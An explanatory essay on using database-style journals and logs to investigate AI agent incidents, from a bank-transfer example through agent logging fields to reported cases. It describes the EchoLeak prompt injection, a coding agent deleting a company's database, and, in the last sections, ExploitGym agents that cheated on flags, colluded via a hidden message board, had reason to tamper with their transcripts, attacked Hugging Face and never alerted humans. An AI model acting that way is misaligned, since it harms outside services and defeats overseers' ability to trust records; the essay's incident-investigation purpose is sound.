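# Replayable journals and readable logs as evidence about an AI system's decisions after an incident

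## How a database journal differs from a readable log

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or came close enough to require an investigation. The system may have paid a refund to the wrong customer, deleted a company's files or entered a computer without permission. Investigators arrive afterwards, so they depend on what the software recorded at the time and what a person can learn from those records.

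Databases have kept both journals and readable logs since at least the 1970s. A journal records exact values in order and is complete enough for software to rebuild or repeat what it covers. A readable log names or summarises events for people and leaves out most of the underlying data. A bank transfer can show what each is useful for.

### A transfer of $100

Suppose a bank's database holds account A with $500 and account B with $200, and a customer moves $100 from A to B. The database has to change A from 500 to 400 and B from 200 to 300. Both changes must happen or neither, so the database treats them as a single unit, a transaction. As it works, it appends records like these to its journal:

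| Sequence number | Transaction | Location | Before image | After image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | T7 | (begin) | | |
| 102 | T7 | account A, balance | 500 | 400 |
| 103 | T7 | account B, balance | 200 | 300 |
| 104 | T7 | (commit) | | |

The sequence number fixes the order of the records. The transaction number identifies the records that belong to one transfer, since records of other customers' transactions may lie between them. The before image and after image are the exact values of a piece of data just before and just after a change. The commit record marks the transaction as complete. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (Gray, McJones and colleagues, 1981) describes the journal of an experimental IBM database, in which a transaction commits at the instant its commit record appears on disk. The journal's records also carried a timestamp and a pointer to the same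 transaction's previous record, so that software could follow one transaction backwards.

If the machine loses power halfway through a transfer, the disk may be out of date, because databases hold recent changes in memory and write them to disk later. After the restart, the disk might show A at 400 and B still at 200. A hundred dollars would be missing, and the balances alone wouldn't be enough to decide how to fix the problem, because two different histories lead to them.

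If the journal ends before record 104, the transfer never committed, so the recovery software undoes it by reading the transaction's records backwards and restoring each before image. Account A returns to $500. If record 104 is there, the transfer committed but not all of its changes had reached the disk, so the software redoes it by writing the after images in order, and account B rises to $300. Either way, the two accounts again add up to $700. The software needs no banking rules because it only copies values.

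Database systems routinely use the journal to undo transactions without anyone reading it. Gray and colleagues estimated that a typical system running one transaction per second had to undo one about twice a minute, mostly because a user had typed something wrong or cancelled.

Recording changes in a journal takes far less work than copying the whole database after every transaction, which could in principle replace the journal. *Recovery Intuition*, a page from Stanford's CS145 database course, rejects full copying with the example of a music service that would have to copy billions of rows because one user had bought an upgrade.

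### The write-ahead rule and checkpoints

Recovery depends on the order in which the database writes to disk. If the new balance of A reached the disk before record 102 did, a crash in between would leave 400 on the disk and no trace of the 500. Databases therefore follow the write-ahead rule, which requires them to record a change safely before carrying it out. According to *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, a page in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, the database may change its data files only after it has logged the change. Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, add a rule for redo, which requires the information needed to repeat a transaction to be in the journal before the database confirms that the transaction is complete. Otherwise, a crash could erase a transfer that a bank had already confirmed.

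Working through a journal that went back to the database's first day would take longer and longer, so the database makes checkpoints. Haerder and Reuter define checkpointing as collecting information in a safe place to limit the redo work after a crash. Typically the database writes its changed data to disk and records in the journal how far it has got. On restart, System R's software read forward from the latest checkpoint and sorted the transactions that had not finished by then into "winners", which had a commit record, and "losers", which had none. It undid the losers and redid the winners. With a checkpoint every five minutes, this took fifteen seconds on average.

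Checkpoints also affect which records survive. According to Microsoft's *SQL Server Transaction Log Architecture and Management*, SQL Server marks the inactive part of its journal as reusable at a checkpoint and later writes new records over it, in some configurations only after a backup. This is sensible for recovery, but an investigator who arrives three weeks later may find that the relevant records are gone.

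### Journals that keep less

Many journals record less than the one in the table above. IBM's *Journal management for distributed relational databases* explains that on the IBM i operating system, the journal always holds the after image, while the administrator chooses whether to add the before image. After images alone let software bring an old copy of a table up to date, but undoing a change requires the old value, which is in the before image.

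Other journals record operations, such as "subtract 100 from A" and "add 100 to B", instead of values. The software redoes a change by performing the operation again and undoes it by performing the reverse. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992), a paper on a recovery method that IBM built into several of its database products, allows for both forms. Operations take less care to record than values but more care to repeat. If account A holds 500, writing 400 into it twice leaves 400, but subtracting 100 twice leaves 300. To prevent this error, the method stores in every page of data the sequence number of the latest change to that page, so the software can check whether a change has already been made.

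A harder problem is that an operation gives the same result a second time only if nothing else influences it. MySQL, another widely used database, can log either the rows that changed or the statements (commands in the database language SQL) that changed them. Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4* lists statements that do not repeat reliably. One deletes a limited number of rows without specifying an order, so a second machine may delete different rows. Another reads the system clock through a certain function.

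The manual also lists auditing the database as an advantage of logging statements. Logging rows is "the safest form of replication", but a reader of the copy can't see which statement ran unless an extra setting adds it. Statement logging therefore suits an auditor better but replays less dependably, and MySQL favors dependable replay. Row logging is the default, according to MySQL's *Binary Logging Formats*, and MySQL tells users to expect it to become the only format.

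### The same transfer in a readable log

A readable log might cover the customer's transfer in one entry:

> 14 March, 10:32. Transfer of $100 from account A to account B completed. Requested by account holder (rent). Approved by M. Lee.

This entry is easy to follow, but it isn't enough to restore the database because it gives the size of the change without the balance before or after. If the disk shows 400 in account A after a crash, nobody can tell from the entry whether that is the balance before the transfer or after it.

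The journal has the opposite gaps. It holds the values 500, 400, 200 and 300 but nothing about rent or M. Lee. IBM's journal entries do name the user, job, program, date and time, so an investigator can tell who made a change and when, but not why or whether anyone approved it. Journals also normally omit data that a program read but didn't change. Gray and colleagues saw no need to record reads, since a read changes nothing and leaves nothing to undo.

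Suppose the bank's program had looked up an out-of-date fraud warning on account B before it paid. The journal would leave out the lookup and show a flawless transfer. Omitting reads suits recovery because it reduces the work of logging. System R's log typically added less than 5 percent to the instructions that a transaction executed, in part because only updates produced records. But what the program read beforehand may explain most of why a payment went out.

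These gaps follow from what journals are for. Haerder and Reuter describe a journal's contents as redundant information, collected "for the sole purpose of recovery" from a crash or a storage failure. A programmer who wanted a history for people to read had to write code to record it. The sample program in Gray and colleagues' paper, a funds transfer much like this one, inserts the date and the customer's request into a separate history table, with the comment "keep audit trail".

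That insertion belongs to the same transaction as the two balance changes, so if the transfer fails and the database undoes it, the history entry disappears too. The table ends up listing only the transfers that went through, but a bank investigating repeated attempts to empty an account would want the failed ones.

Undo also can't reverse effects outside the database. Gray and colleagues point out that once a transaction has committed, the only way to reverse its effect is to run a new transaction that compensates for it. One of their examples of such a commitment is opening a cash drawer. Restoring the old balance in the database doesn't return cash taken from the drawer.

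They also admit to a design error. System R could roll back data, but it had no recovery for the messages that programs sent to users' terminals. The sample program sends the message "TRANSFER DONE" just before the commit, so a crash between the two would leave the customer with a confirmation but no transfer.

The names of these records do not reliably show what they contain. Haerder and Reuter reprint the sample program with its "audit trail" in the history table, and two pages later they use "audit trail" for the record that rebuilds a database after the loss of a disk. IBM also describes its journal as providing an audit trail. "Log" is also ambiguous. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, the opening chapter of *I Heart Logs*, distinguishes the ordinary application log, which is mostly for humans to read, from the log in the database sense, a "commit log or journal" that programs can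 use.

AI researchers have broadened the meaning of "log" again. When Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call for log analysis in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, they mean the systematic study of an agent's inputs and execution as well as its results, which takes much more than a line per event. Someone who hears that "the logs" or "the audit trail" survived an incident therefore learns very little until they see what a record contains.

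### Models, agents and transcripts

The AI models discussed here are programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text. They do this using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A model's context is all the input it receives when it produces its next output, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents, and the results of earlier steps. The only information available to the model is in its context and its weights.

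An agent is a model and its surrounding software, called the harness, which together pursue a task by taking actions. The harness builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is the model's request for an action outside itself, such as running a command or issuing a refund.

In a shop's customer-service agent, for example, the harness assembles a context from the refund policy, a customer's complaint and the order record, and passes it to the model. The model responds with a tool call to refund $100 on the order. The harness forwards the request to the payment system, adds the system's reply to the context and calls the model again. The model may then write a message to the customer. On a long task, this loop can run many times.

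A transcript is the word-for-word record of one agent run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Sometimes it also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) uses the word in much the same way and includes the reasoning.

If the refund turns out to be a mistake, the payment system's database journal will show the shop's balance before and after it. But the model decided to pay based on a policy, a complaint and an order record that it had only read, and a database journal built for recovery would leave out those reads. Working out what an equivalent journal for the model must hold is a separate problem, and a more complicated one than the five columns of a bank's journal suggest.

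### Exactness, readability and replayability

The contrast between a journal and a readable log conflates three properties. A record is exact if it holds the values themselves and not a description of them. It is readable if a person can follow it without special software. It is replayable if software can use it to rebuild or repeat what happened. The bank's journal is exact and replayable while its log is only readable, but these properties can be combined in other ways, so a developer doesn't have to choose between those two combinations.

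A database journal can support redo and undo without being readable. Haerder and Reuter describe journals that store only the difference between a value's old and new versions, which the database computes bit by bit using exclusive-or. If a $100 transfer raises account B's balance from $200 to $300, the journal stores 484. Combining 484 with 200 by exclusive-or gives 300, which redoes the change, and combining it with 300 gives 200, which undoes it. A reader could not tell from 484 alone that someone had moved $100.

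Software can make a journal readable later, though. System R had an optional display operation that turned a journal record into text, and MySQL comes with a program that decodes logged rows. Such software can produce "A changed from 500 to 400" from the journal at any time, but no software can recover the 500 from "transfer of $100 completed". A developer who can keep only one of the two records, and who doesn't yet know what an investigator will ask, therefore has a strong reason to keep the journal and to save reasons and approvals alongside it.

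Whether a record can be replayed also depends on the software that replays it and the state it starts from. According to the O'Reilly chapter, two identical, deterministic processes that begin in the same state and receive the same inputs in the same order will produce the same output and end in the same state. A process is deterministic if nothing outside the recorded inputs affects the result, so timing and clock readings must not change it. Replay from before and after images depends little on this condition because the software only copies values, but replay from operations depends on it heavily. For example, some of MySQL's logged statements fail to reproduce what happened, even though they are exact copies of the commands and fairly easy to read.

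A word-for-word transcript of an agent run is much like those statements. It is exact, since it preserves the words that passed between the model, the user and the tools, and it is readable, since it is largely ordinary language, though a long transcript is tedious to read. Whether it can be replayed is much less certain, because the same model can make a different decision from the same context. Model outputs vary between runs, which is why Anthropic runs several trials of each test.

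The transcript may also lack part of the starting state, such as the model version or the contents of the shop's order database. Software may still be able to step through the run in order by using the recorded outputs instead of calling the model. That can be useful, but the model makes no decisions during this replay.

A transcript is an exact record only of what passed through the run. Anthropic's guide distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment where the agent acted. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the customer has a seat only if the booking is in the airline's database. In 1981, a System R program could likewise display "TRANSFER DONE" when no transfer had been made. The transcript preserves the booking agent's exact words, but an investigator has to check the airline's database to find out whether the booking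 exists, and that database's journal to find out whether it ever did.

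## What a journal entry for an AI decision must contain

When an agent decides something and acts on it, the model's output becomes part of its context, and the tool call may alter something outside, such as a bank balance, a file or another company's server. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, makes the same distinction between what it calls the epistemic state and the world state. A journal for agents therefore needs images of the context before and after the model's output, and of the outside world before and after the tool call.

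In a short run, the context and the weights are easy to record. The context after a step is normally the context before it, with the model's output and the tool's reply added at the end. The harness can store each piece once, and software can rebuild the context at any step by joining the pieces in order. The weights stay the same throughout, so the entry only has to identify the model's version.

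### A refund of $4,821

Suppose a customer of an online shop complains to its support agent about a cracked kettle. The kettle cost $48 and the order number is 4821. The agent takes the order number for the price and refunds $4,821. The shop's readable log has one line about it:

> Refund issued for order 4821.

The line is true, and a manager who skims a day's refunds would pass over it. A journal entry for the same step might hold the following:

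| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| System prompt | "You handle complaints for the shop. Refund damaged goods in full." |
| Messages | The customer's complaint: "The kettle from order 4821 arrived cracked. I'd like my money back." |
| Retrieved text | Reply from the order database: "4821 48.00 1 KETTLE" |
| Tool definitions | issue_refund (order, amount): pays the amount, in dollars, to the customer who placed the order |
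| Model version | Name requested: support-model. Name reported by the provider: support-model-2026-10-02 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed |
| Raw output | "Refunding the full price of $4,821", then a call to issue_refund with order 4821 and amount 4821.00 |
| Tool arguments | Order 4821, amount 4821.00 |
| Tool result | Accepted, refund reference R-7730 |
| Ledger before | Shop's balance $61,300.00 |
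| Ledger after | Shop's balance $56,479.00 |

The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model. The sampling settings control how random the model's word choices are, and a seed is a number that makes those random choices repeatable.

An investigator can find the error by comparing the amount in the tool arguments with the retrieved text. The agent asked for a refund of 4821.00, but the order database gave the price as 48.00. The ledger alone would not reveal the error, because it shows that $4,821 left the account, and a shop that also sells furniture might refund that much every week. The retrieved text also suggests how the confusion arose, because the database returned a row of figures without column headings. The entry can't show whether headings would have prevented the mistake, so investigators would have to test that with experiments.

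The remaining fields matter because several quite different faults could produce the same log line and the same loss:

| Where the fault lies | Price in retrieved text | Amount in raw output | Amount in tool arguments | Fall in ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread the order | 48.00 | 4821.00 | 4821.00 | 4,821 |
| The order database held a wrong price | 4821.00 | 4821.00 | 4821.00 | 4,821 |
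| The harness garbled the request | 48.00 | 48.00 | 4821.00 | 4,821 |
| The payment system paid the wrong sum | 48.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 4,821 |

The fall in the ledger is the same in every row, so a reader can't use it to tell the faults apart. That takes all three of the other columns, and if the developer drops any one of them, two of the faults look alike. This is why the entry lists the model's raw output separately from the tool arguments the harness makes from it, although the two usually agree.

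*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. The paper calls such an action covered but not recoverable. It also proves that if a rule that software can check depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. For example, if the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, the entry above can't show whether the agent broke that rule, because it has no field for approvals.

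An entry should also record what authorized an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a record that connects the original request with the permission scope, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data touched and any escalation to a person. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents that involve agents, adds the agent's level of autonomy, both as designed and in practice. These can differ if, for example, a shop requires a manager to approve large refunds but the manager clicks "approve" on all of them.

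Developers can already collect most of this. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents a research tool called TRACE that logs the system prompt, the complete context before each model call, the request as sent to the provider, every tool definition and tool call, and changes to memory and files. It also stores both the model name requested and the model name the provider reports, because the same requested name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

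A journal entry must also include the text the agent retrieved. Database journals omit reads, but in the refund case half of the evidence is in what the agent read. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the passages that entered the context, rather than everything the agent could have looked up. A note that the agent "had access to the order database" would not show that the column headings were missing.

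The write-ahead rule also applies here. The harness should save everything down to the tool arguments before it sends a payment request, so that a crash partway through leaves evidence that the agent tried to pay. If it writes the entry afterwards, a crash may leave a completed payment with no record.

### From fields to causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds and ask what information investigators would need to identify each. They draw on how aviation and other safety-critical fields study human error.

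System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the harness code. Contextual factors are specific to one use and include how someone set the task and what tools and information were available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice or understand something, choose well, or carry out an action properly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to sort failures and don't assume a human-like mind behind them.

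The kettle refund had all three causes. The system prompt never told the agent to check the amount against the price. The order database returned figures without headings, and the refund tool accepted a sum a hundred times what the customer had paid. The agent then misunderstood the figures and took one number for another. Each cause suggests a different repair, and a shop that found only the agent's mistake might replace the model but keep a refund tool that pays out any amount.

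The information also comes in three kinds. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including the harness. System documentation and access covers model and system versions, change logs, settings and, for serious incidents, access to the system itself. Tool information covers what each tool can do, how the agent got access to it, what errors occurred and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. These records of the tool's state are the framework's closest equivalent to a database's before and after images.

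Ezell and colleagues link reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps to all three kinds of cause, but they link information about tools only to contextual factors. They mark two items as useful mainly for reconstructing an incident: the system's configuration, such as its version, temperature and random seed, and access to the model and the system around it. Reconstruction also requires the model's complete inputs. An investigator can learn almost nothing about what went wrong from the temperature of 0.7 in the refund entry, but anyone who wants to run the same model under the same conditions needs it.

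Facts about training belong in separate documentation, which the entry can cite by version number. Under the framework, an incident report may include a redacted log, but the developer should by default keep the full log for at least an initial period, and investigators can request it.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its users' email and files. Researchers found that an attacker could make Copilot's model reveal private data by sending a user an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could identify a cause of each kind from the public advisories. The harness had failed to filter the malicious input or catch the harmful output, and the inbox contained a malicious request.

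On the cognitive side, though, Ezell and colleagues were left with two explanations. The model may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To choose between these, they ask for logs of the email and the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces, and the change logs for Copilot's defenses. The case is a good argument for keeping such records, but it doesn't test the framework, because they had only public information and could not find out whether the fuller records would have shown which explanation was right. Reasoning traces might well not have shown this, since a model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produced its action.

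### Changes that a log of tool calls misses

The kettle refund took only a few steps, but in a run of several hours, the harness begins to rewrite the context instead of only adding to it. The most common rewrite is compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue.

The journal has to hold the context as it stood after compaction, or at least the summary and the point at which it replaced the original messages. Suppose a manager tells the support agent in the morning never to refund more than an item's price. At noon, a summary that omits this instruction replaces the earlier messages, and in the afternoon the agent breaks the rule by refunding $4,821. A log of tool calls would show only the refund. An investigator who joined all the recorded messages in order would be worse off, because the rebuilt context would include the instruction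 and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, build a record around changes of this kind. They distinguish four places where an agent's information sits: the working context, the full session history, memory that persists between runs, and the environment. They identify eight kinds of transfer between these places, only one of which is an action through a tool, and have the harness record every transfer.

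In one test cited by Shah and Kathrotia, compaction software preserved on average only 17 percent of the constraints that users had set. Software that merges notes in an agent's memory can also lose information. For example, it may turn "customer says a manager approved this refund" into "a manager approved this refund". In other research they cite, merging kept a claim but lost the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. To trace such a note, an investigator needs to know which text it came from, who wrote it and which earlier notes it replaced.

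Rollbacks are harder still. When an agent goes down a wrong path, the harness may restore the files and cut the failed steps out of the context. *Revisable by Design* treats the context as something that can always be rolled back by cutting off its end. But the server that runs the model may cache intermediate results from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia report that results left over from an abandoned path changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the new request did not contain the discarded text. A perfect copy of the request would not have explained those decisions. Rebuilding the cache resolved every case, and they expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps its cache across the rollback.

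Prompts and harness code also change between runs. In May 2025, as Ezell and colleagues recount, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record of the tool calls would not have shown the cause. To detect such changes, Shah and Kathrotia record a hash of each rule file and tool definition that the harness loads. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. It can reveal that someone altered the prompt between runs, but the developer has to keep the old versions to find out what changed.

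The records share one format. Each gives the type of transfer, the time, the component that acted, the authority it had, and any checks the harness ran. It also identifies the inputs and outputs, which serve as before and after images. The record mostly holds hashes and pointers, and the full text is kept in a separate store.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 runs of several steps each. Half were harmless, and half contained a fault that they had planted. The faults came in six families of twenty, including constraints lost in compaction, approvals used again after a rollback, and memories that had lost the limits of their source. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with a log in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software:

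| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry log | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The last two rows differ because simple text matching couldn't detect constraints that a summary had lost through paraphrase. Shah and Kathrotia also removed fields one group at a time. Without the identifiers that link each output to its inputs, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Without the fields for authority and the server's cache, it fell to 65.0 percent, and without the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text, it fell to 83.3 percent.

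These figures show that investigators can't use a log to detect a change it doesn't record. They are weaker evidence of how well the design would work in a real investigation, because the same two people chose the faults and the fields meant to catch them. Shah and Kathrotia say that live agents need broader tests. Their design also relies on an honest harness and model server, and on an operator who can't rewrite the records. If an agent acts through a route the harness doesn't monitor, the journal will have no entry for that action. Where a commercial provider hides its cache, the harness can only record the cache's state as unknown.

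### Four holders of one record

If the shop rents its model from one company and processes payments through another, no single organisation can write all of the refund entry above. The model provider holds the context it received and the output it returned, tied to the shop's account. The shop, as deployer, holds the harness, its version history and the order database. The payment company holds the ledger, and the customer holds the original complaint and a bank statement.

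Each record holder sees something the others don't. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a model provider sees what crosses its own interface but not the agent's tools or actions in the world. A service that an agent harms has a record of the traffic but no indication of the model, session or account behind it.

They illustrate this with a 2026 incident in which an agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct the agent's actions. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its evaluation. No one established where the attack had come from until the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic.

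Chocron and colleagues propose a way to match the two halves. An authorised party puts a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference code, into something the agent will read, then asks the provider to search a narrow window of its logs for that string. Detection was nearly perfect when nobody tried to evade it. But the method requires a cooperative provider and an agent that is still reading, so it helps little once the agent has stopped. It also doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own machines.

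Users also hold part of the record. Ezell and colleagues mention the permissions and accounts a user gave the agent, the user's browser settings, and the software installed on the user's computer, and suggest that developers ask users to share this information voluntarily. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that a deployer may not be able to monitor the context that users supply. Adding more services to the chain splits the record further, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that there may be no single party that holds all of it.

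*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for agent developers to build the logging, deployers to configure and protect it, and whoever runs the layer that coordinates several agents to keep those agents' records coherent across organisations. An investigator must also be able to join the records these parties produce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, recommends that every outside effect carry a link to the records that justified it. In the refund case, the reference R-7730 could provide this link if it appears in both the shop's journal and the payment company's ledger.

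Hashes can help link records without exposing their contents. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a signed log for agents that work across organisations. The log records the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments, but not the prompt or the output. If the shop later produces the arguments "order 4821, amount 4821.00", the other organisation can check them against its hash, but it can't recover them from the hash if the shop has lost them.

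Sometimes a record lacks the data itself. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and its backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. PocketOS did not hold the before image (the data as it stood before the deletion), although one had existed all along.

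### Actions that no before image can reverse

Railway could restore the PocketOS data because the database was on its own servers and the old values still made sense there. Many of an agent's actions don't meet both conditions, and for those the analogy with a database journal begins to fail.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The party that acted must be able to write it back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A good journal can satisfy only the first condition. PocketOS failed the second because it depended on Railway. An email to a customer fails the third as soon as the customer reads it.

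Restoring a before image can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then undid the first edit in different ways. Restoring the whole saved file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved copy with both later versions removed only the first edit, but when the two edits touched the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve. In the kettle refund case, if the shop has taken $2,000 in new sales by the time someone notices the overpayment, writing $61,300 back into the ledger would erase those sales. The right correction is a new entry that recovers the overpayment.

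In database research, *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) proposes delaying actions that nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash, until the transaction commits, so that they don't happen if it fails first. *Cordon* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. The system can roll back local changes, but it has to delay, audit or compensate for effects that outsiders can see. Delaying works for an email that can wait for a check, but less well when the agent needs another company's reply before it can continue.

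Gray also discusses that situation, using the example of a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels for a customer who then cancels. Each booking is a finished transaction at another company, so only a compensating transaction can cancel it. Gray proposes that every such step return the name and details of its compensating transaction, which the larger job stores in its log. If no automatic remedy exists, the compensation may be a request for human help. For the refund, the journal entry would hold the reference R-7730 and the procedure for reclaiming an overpayment.

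Researchers disagree about what counts as compensation. *Revisable by Design* gives a sent email as an example of an action that a correction can compensate for. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes sending an email as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter view fits an incident better because, although a correction may limit the harm, the recipient of an email that disclosed a customer's address still knows the address.

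An irreversible action can still leave good evidence. If an agent sends an email, the journal can record the exact text, the recipients, the time and the mail server's reply, so an investigator can establish what was sent. A change on someone else's server leaves less evidence. The agent's journal holds the request and the response, but it includes the old value (the before image) only if the agent happened to read it before making the change. Otherwise, the before image exists only in the server operator's records, if the operator kept it.

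## Whether the record is complete and can be trusted

A journal entry can have every field filled in and still mislead an investigator. In the kettle case, a crash might have erased the entry for an earlier refund to the same customer. The payment system might have replied "Accepted" without paying anything. Or an employee might have changed 4821.00 to 48.00 a week later to hide the mistake. So an investigator needs to know whether the journal covers everything the agent did, whether the entries were true when the harness wrote them, and whether anyone has altered them since.

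A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the others. If the shop had sealed each journal entry as soon as it was written, the employee could not have changed the amount, but the seal would also have preserved a false "Accepted". The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised all three problems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied their software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff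 members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon found another way to produce the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the belief still gave the agents a reason to tamper with the records that investigators would later depend on. It also seems to have been the main motive for the attack, since the agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Database recovery mostly guards against crashes, which happen regardless of what the journal contains, whereas here the agents under investigation were trying to change the record.

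The investigators visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August, for six days in total. Their copy of the message board had about 1.2 million entries. These made up just over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, many millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they requested data from OpenAI, which supplied it. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

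### Checking the transcripts against the message board

Estimating how much is missing from a record is hard without a second record to compare it with. METR used the message board as the second record. Some agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts would show an agent writing it. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one.

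At the time of the first test, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the search had found the writers of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found the writers of six. OpenAI then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 percent. Without the message board, the investigators might not have known that they had been studying a minority of the relevant activity.

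OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose these by a simpler rule, taking every run of the two models on ExploitGym between 7 and 13 July whose text mentioned the board's location. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the search found the exact action behind 93 and, for six more, only the agent that had probably written the message. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90 percent of it.

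Because the sample of 100 is small, finding 93 actions is compatible with a true share of about 86 to 97 percent. The agents ran in containers, isolated software environments that sometimes reset. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. METR separately estimated that resets removed 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they had found the board, which is consistent with the sample. System R's history table lost failed transfers in a similar way.

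Other transcripts broke off early. One sampled message appeared about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended, apparently sent by a program the agent had left running.

The sampling method also can't detect activity that left no message on the main board, and the agents used other channels. They left messages elsewhere on the same server and passed files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the server. METR found this plausible but didn't investigate it carefully. Its scans of the transcripts suggested that channels outside the server carried only a small minority of the communication.

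The gaps in the record make little difference to the finding that hundreds of agents took part in the attack. They matter more to the finding that no agent tried to alert a human, because a single counterexample in the missing part would overturn it. The investigators also saw weak circumstantial evidence that some resets resulted from the agents' own experiments with tampering. If so, the missing part may contain more misconduct than the surviving part.

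### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. Without them, an investigator can't reliably tell which of two agents acted first, or whether an agent had read a message before it joined the attack. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available.

METR estimated the times of steps from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. It spaced the steps between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, step 120 would get the time 14:10. This treats every step as equally long, so one slow command can make the estimates around it inaccurate.

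To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test was easier than the real task because known times tended to cluster, so a hidden one usually had others close by.

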